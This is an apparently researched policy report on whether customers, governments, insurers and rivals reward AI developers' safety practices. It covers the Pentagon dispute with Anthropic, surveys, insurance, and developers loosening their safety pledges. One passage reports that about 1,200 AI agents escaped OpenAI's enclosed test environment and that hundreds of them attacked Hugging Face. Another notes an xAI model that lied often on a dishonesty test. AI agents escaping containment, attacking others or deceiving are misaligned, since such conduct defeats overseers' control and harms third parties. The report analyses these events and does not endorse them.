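Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government agencies supply less than 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, according to the company's prospectus. This figure probably understates what Anthropic lost, because the company published it eight months after Trump's order, when some agencies may already have left, and because it excludes private contractors such as Lockheed Martin.

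The lost contract was worth $200 million, more than 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much in less than two days, so the sacrifice looks smaller in hindsight than it was when Amodei refused the terms.

Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concludes from the speed-up in Anthropic's growth in March that businesses "shrugged off" the Pentagon's threat. That fairly describes Ramp's customers overall, but they lean towards technology firms, and few are likely to be large defence contractors. The net gain of 6.2 percentage points in March could also hide departures. Ramp would have reported the same figure if 7% of businesses had joined and 0.8% had left over the label.

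In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is weak evidence that customers did so, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's rapid growth doesn't prove that no customers did, either.

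While the September ruling stands, contractors that rely on Claude for government work risk breaching their contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A company with one small military project might find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether than to keep it out of that project. Such a company would not appear in any count of lost government sales.

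A hostile government can also restrict a developer's sales to other customers. In June, export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 forced Anthropic to disable both models for every customer until the Commerce Department lifted the controls. It is unclear whether the dispute with the Pentagon influenced the decision to impose them. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic still rose by 1.4 percentage points that month.

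## Which buyers reward safety?

The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for being too restrictive while businesses kept signing up, so a developer can lose some kinds of customer over a decision and keep others. A buyer can reward safety only if it can tell which developers are safer, cares about the harm and can switch to another developer. Consumers and businesses say that safety matters to them, but they mostly mean accurate answers and protection for their own data. Governments have blocked AI products over harm to other people, though some also want fewer restrictions on the AI they buy. Insurers could charge careful developers' customers lower premiums, but there is little sign that they do.

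### What consumers would pay for

Zou's June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users included an experiment in which each person made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans for an assistant, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price and in how they handled conversations. Because Zou varied each feature independently, the choices show how much more people would pay to avoid a particular way of handling conversations.

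| Feature | Value of avoiding it, per month | Choices in which people gave it as the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers read conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| Answers contain sponsored content | $6.46 | 16% |
| The company trains its models on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | not applicable | 38% |

The value of keeping human reviewers out rose to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. All three features affect the user directly, and none concerns harm to other people.

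Nobody in the experiment had to pay, and people did less to protect their privacy outside it. More than 80% worried about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained on their conversations. People who don't know that are unlikely to know how long the developer tested its model. Zou works for Profound, a marketing-technology company, so the results on sponsored answers in particular need independent confirmation.

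Trust was more closely tied to use than to reputation, especially for Claude. Among people who knew about Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Among people who had never used them, the figures were higher for ChatGPT (54%) and Gemini (60%). The survey took place about three months after the Pentagon dispute, so the publicity had not given Claude the reputation of its larger rivals. Using an assistant may build trust, but people may also choose one they already trust, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

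Trust did not bring Claude a large share either. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, yet only 7% of all users relied mainly on Claude. Many people also use chatbots without trusting the industry. In a Pew survey, 49% of American adults used chatbots and 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). At least 8% of adults must therefore do both.

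### Would a safety label change their minds?

No known experiment has asked consumers to choose between assistants that differ in how thoroughly their developers tested for dangerous abilities. Two recent choice experiments leave such testing out of their published designs. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2026) describes a plan to vary the provider, performance, access and price of the assistants offered to about 5,000 Americans. *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?* (Benedetti and Blasco, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,310 students in six European countries that included price, accuracy, privacy and usage limits, among other features.

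Surveys that ask people whether they value safety don't show whether buyers reward developers for following safety norms, because respondents may mean something else by "safety". In *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025) asked 379 people to rate what matters in a language model. Safety scored 86.6 out of 100, almost level with privacy at 87.3 and well above performance at 75.8. But the people they interviewed judged safety by criteria such as unbiased answers and careful handling of data. A developer could meet both of these criteria without testing whether its model helps someone make a weapon.

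The experiments closest to this question use labels. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) showed people fictional AI systems, such as one that screens job applications. They told some participants that a panel of experts had checked the system and awarded it a "trustworthy AI" label. In the largest of three studies, which had 846 participants, mostly in Britain, the label raised people's intention to use the system by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust an unlabelled one less.

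If consumers responded the same way to real products, a developer without a label would lose some customers to a labeled rival. However, the researchers told participants when a system had no label, which companies rarely do. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) tested labels showing a low, medium or high level of data protection on 102 people. They trusted a product with no label about as much as one rated medium. A company with a low rating would therefore gain trust by hiding it.

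Voluntary labels are therefore likely to miss the developers that most need checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about consumer goods, where commercial incentives led many manufacturers to take part in safety testing, but getting all of them to do so often required a law.

For now, consumers can compare what companies say about themselves. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in December 2025. Only xAI had no stated policy on self-harm or hate speech. None of the four named anyone accountable for responsible AI. A consumer who checked the websites could have noticed xAI's omission before the January scandal, but Grok's very small share of paying users was the same before and after the scandal.

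### Businesses check what could hurt them

Companies have better ways to find out what they are buying. A large company usually reviews a supplier's security before signing a contract. It asks where the supplier stores data, how long the supplier keeps it and who can read it, and often wants an independent auditor's report. A developer that cannot answer may lose the sale before anyone compares the models.

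The most useful recent survey is Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), which covers 3,003 American managers who influence business decisions. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accuracy and quality very important in deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform. Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75%, followed by legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73%. Only 52% said the same of total cost, which ranked eighth of 12 factors. Morning Consult does not name testing for catastrophic risk among the factors, though a compliance department might ask about such testing where a law requires it.

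Managers' reasons for changing their AI setup are better evidence than their ratings of importance, since they can rate everything as very important. Among the largest companies that had changed their setup in the past year, 49% gave better quality as a major reason, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance, and only 22% gave lower cost. Most of the changes were additions, as 44% of the largest companies had added a platform and 5% had reduced the number they used. A developer with weak security may therefore miss out on new business long before it loses existing customers. Sales figures also offer some support, since Ramp's economist partly blamed slow sales of Fable on Anthropic's rule on keeping users' data.

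Surveys from firms that serve the technology industry deserve less weight. In a survey by the analyst firm Futurum, data handling and privacy controls ranked ahead of price (51% to 45%) as a criterion for choosing an AI supplier. According to Subscription Insider's *Survey*, 77% of decision-makers at large organizations reconsider their AI suppliers at least every six months, but only 150 people took part. Reconsidering a supplier is also much easier than replacing one whose model runs inside the company's own software.

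A business can also test models itself, sometimes very cheaply. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) describes tests of six models on the kinds of messages that Nigerian financial firms handle. Before any fixes, Mistral Small produced harmful output 99.4% of the time. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 81.8% of genuine bank messages. Both models had strong safety reputations, and the general benchmarks that buyers often consult would not have revealed these problems. All the tests together cost less than $2.50 in model fees.

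These tests cover faults that would hurt the firm or its own clients. The firm could not sensibly check whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because that takes specialists and dangerous information, and it would have little commercial reason to pay for the work. So a developer runs a real risk of failing a customer's trial if it cuts reliability testing, but not if it cuts weapons testing.

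### Governments push in both directions

Unlike an ordinary buyer, a government can act on behalf of people who never used the product. Three countries did so in January 2026 when they blocked Grok over sexual images. But officials could see that harm without reading a test report or noticing that one was missing.

DeepSeek has faced many more bans, mostly because of where it sends data. Italy blocked its app in January 2025, citing a lack of information about its use of personal data, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026). South Korea suspended new downloads that February and allowed them again in late April. Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic barred it from government use. At least 17 American states had done the same by November 2025, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*.

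On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security announced a ban on the use of DeepSeek by civilian federal agencies, according to Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026). The department warned that using DeepSeek could send sensitive data to China, where the law gives the government wide access to company servers. It also said the models might contain malware or other weaknesses, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

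The main objection to DeepSeek was that Chinese law applied to its servers, so publishing a thorough report on weapons and hacking tests would not have removed that objection. The bans on DeepSeek would not have covered an American developer that published no such report. India's finance ministry had broader data protection concerns and asked its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work.

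Banning an app from government devices removes few of its users. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* explains that the new American order also covers contractors and products that other companies build with DeepSeek's models, so it could have a larger effect. A software company that sells to both federal agencies and private customers might replace DeepSeek everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. The Pentagon's supply-chain label gives some of Anthropic's customers a similar reason to drop Claude.

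That label resulted from the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy, which favours suppliers that impose fewer restrictions. In July 2025, President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Suppliers could meet part of this requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and evaluations, so the order could reward openness while discouraging some of the limits that developers place on answers.

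Neither policy penalizes a developer for testing more. A company could spend months checking its model for dangerous abilities and then accept the Pentagon's wording, or it could skip those checks and still qualify under either policy. Unlike other buyers, governments can demand test records by law, as the EU now does, but these purchasing rules make little use of that power.

### Why insurers barely distinguish between developers

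Insurance could give customers a financial reason to choose safer models, even if they never read system cards. Suppose a business is choosing between two equally good models that each cost $200,000 a year. If an insurer charged $60,000 to cover losses from one and $40,000 for the other, the safer model would be $20,000 cheaper overall.

There is no public evidence that insurers charge customers less for using safer AI models. Most insurers do not yet price AI separately, and an insurer that doesn't ask which model a customer uses cannot charge less for a safer one. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither include nor exclude AI explicitly, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected such policies to cover most or all of the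 kinds of AI loss seen so far.

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI losses. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The insurer Berkley has written an exclusion for any claim arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG sought permission for exclusions but said it had no immediate plans to use them.

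A blanket exclusion applies equally to customers of the most and least careful developers. It may make businesses wary of AI in general, but it gives them no reason to switch from one model to another.

Specialist cover is more promising because insurers often run simulated tasks to estimate how often a system will make mistakes, which Hindustan Times describes as an audit in practice. A model that failed less often could get its users a lower premium or a higher limit. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat and found that insurers were specializing by type of loss, with Munich Re emphasizing declining model performance and Armilla emphasizing false answers. Those are risks to the business using the model, so any discount would mainly reward reliability.

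The amounts of cover are also small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for model errors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), some cyber policies with $5 million of cover might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and a policy written with hackers in mind may pay nothing when a company's own AI agent deletes its files using a valid password.

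Insurers especially fear one model failing for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and can set its prices to match. If every business uses the same model and they all fail together, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Some insurers therefore refuse to cover such events.

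AI developers cannot buy enough insurance against a disaster. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told a reporter that the largest developers would pay for billions of dollars of liability cover, but that nobody sells it. A developer that skips tests for catastrophic risks therefore doesn't face higher premiums on a large disaster policy, because it can't buy one.

David Sacks, who predicted in 2024 that the more careful companies would lose, has suggested another way insurance could matter. Directors are usually insured against personal lawsuits. Sacks argued that an insurer could sometimes refuse to pay if staff had reported the safety problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement. That might make directors take warnings seriously, but could also make them reluctant to have staff write warnings down.

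### Which departures can each group punish?

| Group | What it can find out | What harm it bears | How easily it can leave | Departures it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Refusals, prices and public scandals | Bad answers and misuse of their own data | In minutes, though habit and saved conversations hold many back | Weak data protection or reliability testing, once the results become obvious |
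| Businesses | Audit reports, contract terms and the results of their own trials | Faults, leaks and lawsuits | Easily if they already use several models, slowly if they have built one into their software | Poor reliability testing and missing documents that they ask for |
| Governments | Visible harm, and test records where the law lets them demand these | Threats to security and harm to the public | They can ban a product, but replacing one they depend on takes time | Any departure they detect, including restrictions they dislike |
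| Insurers | Results of tests that they require before selling cover | Only losses that they agree to cover | They can refuse cover or exclude AI when a policy ends | Frequent errors, but hardly any shortcut on catastrophic risk |

A developer that shortens its tests for weapons risks is unlikely to lose buyers in any of these groups unless a government finds out. Businesses could change this by having their purchasing departments reject any model without the catastrophic-risk summary that California already requires of large developers. The check would take minutes, but it wouldn't show whether the tests behind a summary were weak.

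## Do rivals copy a developer that departs from the norm?

Rivals can cancel whatever a developer gains or loses by departing from a norm if they copy it. Suppose three developers have 40%, 30% and 30% of a market. One of the smaller two cuts its safety tests short, releases a month early and rises to 33%. If the other two then cut their tests as well, everyone releases a month early and the shares return to roughly where they started, but shorter tests are now the norm. Similarly, a developer that tests for longer than its rivals might slip to 27%, but it should win back most of the customers it lost if they lengthen their tests to match.

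After rivals copy a developer, market shares may not fully return to their earlier levels, because some customers who switched will stay out of habit. Still, a shortcut or extra care changes market share little if rivals copy it within weeks. So far rivals have quickly copied Anthropic's safety documents, but there is less evidence of them copying expensive safety measures. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also described circumstances in which they would do less on safety if other developers did less.

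### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI released a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised frameworks the same month. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for the later rules in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt theirs, and that some companies have since installed filters like its own to block requests for help with biological weapons.

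Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top". Its chief executive explains how it is supposed to work in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company for that reason. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect.

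Amodei's main example is therefore competition for staff. He names no developer that adopted a safety practice because it was losing customers, so the spread of frameworks is poor evidence that frameworks win sales. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think it values, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

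Government pressure explains much of the timing. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and Google DeepMind released its framework days before the Seoul summit. Most later frameworks came after companies had promised them to governments. OpenAI may have moved so early because Amodei and Anthropic's other founders had worked there and the two companies worried about many of the same dangers. Competition probably helped too, but nobody can separate its effect from those of government pressure and staff ties, because all three pushed the same companies in the same direction within a few months.

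It is also easier for a developer to copy a safety document than to do what the document requires. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a programming model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Similarly, the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care adopted its code but did not improve faster than companies that had not joined.

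The quickest imitation came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company, similar to what its employees have. Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By the end of the month, six companies had signed the White House accord, which also provides for outside checks but is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

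OpenAI had its own reasons to accept outside evaluators. In July, about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from the enclosed system where it was testing them, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers are also not fully keeping the promise. Mowshowitz reports that they are letting evaluators in without giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

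Sometimes no rival copies a developer that departs from the norm. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* takes this as a sign that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

### Permission to do less

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly.

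Such a clause could discourage shortcuts, because a developer has less to gain from taking one if it expects OpenAI to do the same. It could also let the least careful developer loosen the rules for everyone. Which effect is stronger depends on whether that developer would mind being matched, and a developer that is already far behind may not mind.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic replaced that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), blaming a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that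 unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic was not copying a rival that had already done this. It wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely. Its other reasons were that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research group RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

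Anthropic's new policy has an appendix on competitors, which the company kept when it revised the policy in April. The last row of the table is an inference from what the appendix leaves out. "Highly capable" here means roughly "able to compress two years of past AI progress into one."

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
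| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

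The old pledge would have mattered most in the last situation, which may also be the most common. Amodei has said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no other developer is close.

Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard safety policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not accept the lost returns. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies were themselves to blame for the race because they had stalled regulation for years. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make commitments if Anthropic can't.

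Anthropic argues that rivals follow a careful company in a "race to the top", yet it dropped its pledge to pause because it expected rivals to keep going without it. These arguments seem to conflict, but they can both be true if rivals copy easy practices and ignore burdensome ones, which fits the record so far. Anthropic never had to pause under the old pledge, so how rivals would have responded is unknown. The pledge also wasn't binding, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it is a binding promise that leads competitors to slow down.

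There is little direct evidence that developers copy a rival's weaker safety practices. Google, OpenAI and xAI all released models with late or missing safety documents between March and July 2025. They may have been copying one another, but each could equally have been in a hurry. Determining which would require internal records in which staff justified an omission by pointing to a rival's.

### What the companies think it costs to slow down alone

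In 2026, AI company leaders and employees made several proposals for developers to slow down together. In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In a September essay, Amodei called for common limits on the rate of progress, which he said would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could relax these limits as safeguards improved.

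In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models while it improved safety and security. It called the pause a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that common standards would let a developer be cautious without falling behind its rivals.

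Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

These statements show that executives at both companies expect slowing down alone to hurt a company, but they are weaker evidence of how much. Neither company has published an estimate of the customers it lost, and a company that wants common rules has an interest in making a lone slowdown sound costly. Anthropic's nine-week restriction of Mythos may have cost it only about 2% of a year's revenue. Delaying training could cost more than delaying release, though, because it can also delay every later model.

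OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down anyway, so they evidently thought they could bear a delay of weeks. OpenAI slowed down after a frightening incident of its own. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay and presents it as an experiment that the company could extend. Rivals therefore have little assurance about how long the delay will last.

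According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute describes a similar problem with two competitors. In one version, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In another, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to catch up. The columnist adds that outsiders cannot see how fast a company is improving its AI, because a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who could check from inside. Without them, a developer can copy a rival's published framework but cannot tell whether the rival has slowed down.

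### Who would gain from a common rule?

Opponents call these proposals regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to protect itself from competition. Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when it asked everyone to slow down (Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, goes further, arguing that heavy rules would crush new companies that cannot afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules.

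The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and paperwork cost a small company more in proportion to its sales, although Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier developers. He also proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would most burden whichever company had the strongest new model, and could give followers time to catch up. A leader trying to lock in its market share would be unlikely to choose it. Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

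### What rivals may lawfully agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the court saw no other purpose, it would probably condemn the agreement however good the safety reasons were.

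Copying a rival is much safer than agreeing with one. The table draws mainly on Felstead (2026), *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

| What developers do | Position under American competition law |
|---|---|
| One independently adopts a rival's published practice | Section 1 does not apply without an agreement |
| They share information about cyber threats | A 2015 law exempts this |
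| They test models or research safeguards together | Courts would probably weigh benefits against harms |
| They agree to pause development | Courts might condemn it outright, and the law that protects joint research excludes limits on output |

The law therefore lets developers copy each other's frameworks, but makes it risky for them to promise each other to slow down together so that a cautious company doesn't have to do so alone. Felstead suggests that Congress could allow pauses tied to specific dangers, for a limited time and subject to review.

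On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they allege the companies made the deal in public, and that their complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. If courts accept that theory, even a published promise to match rivals' restraint could become risky, because a plaintiff could call the promise an offer and the rivals' restraint an acceptance.

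Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

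A law that made every frontier developer slow down would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies could obey it without making agreements with each other. It would also bind developers that did not want to copy a careful rival. Amodei's November proposals call for such a law, but Congress had not passed one by early December.
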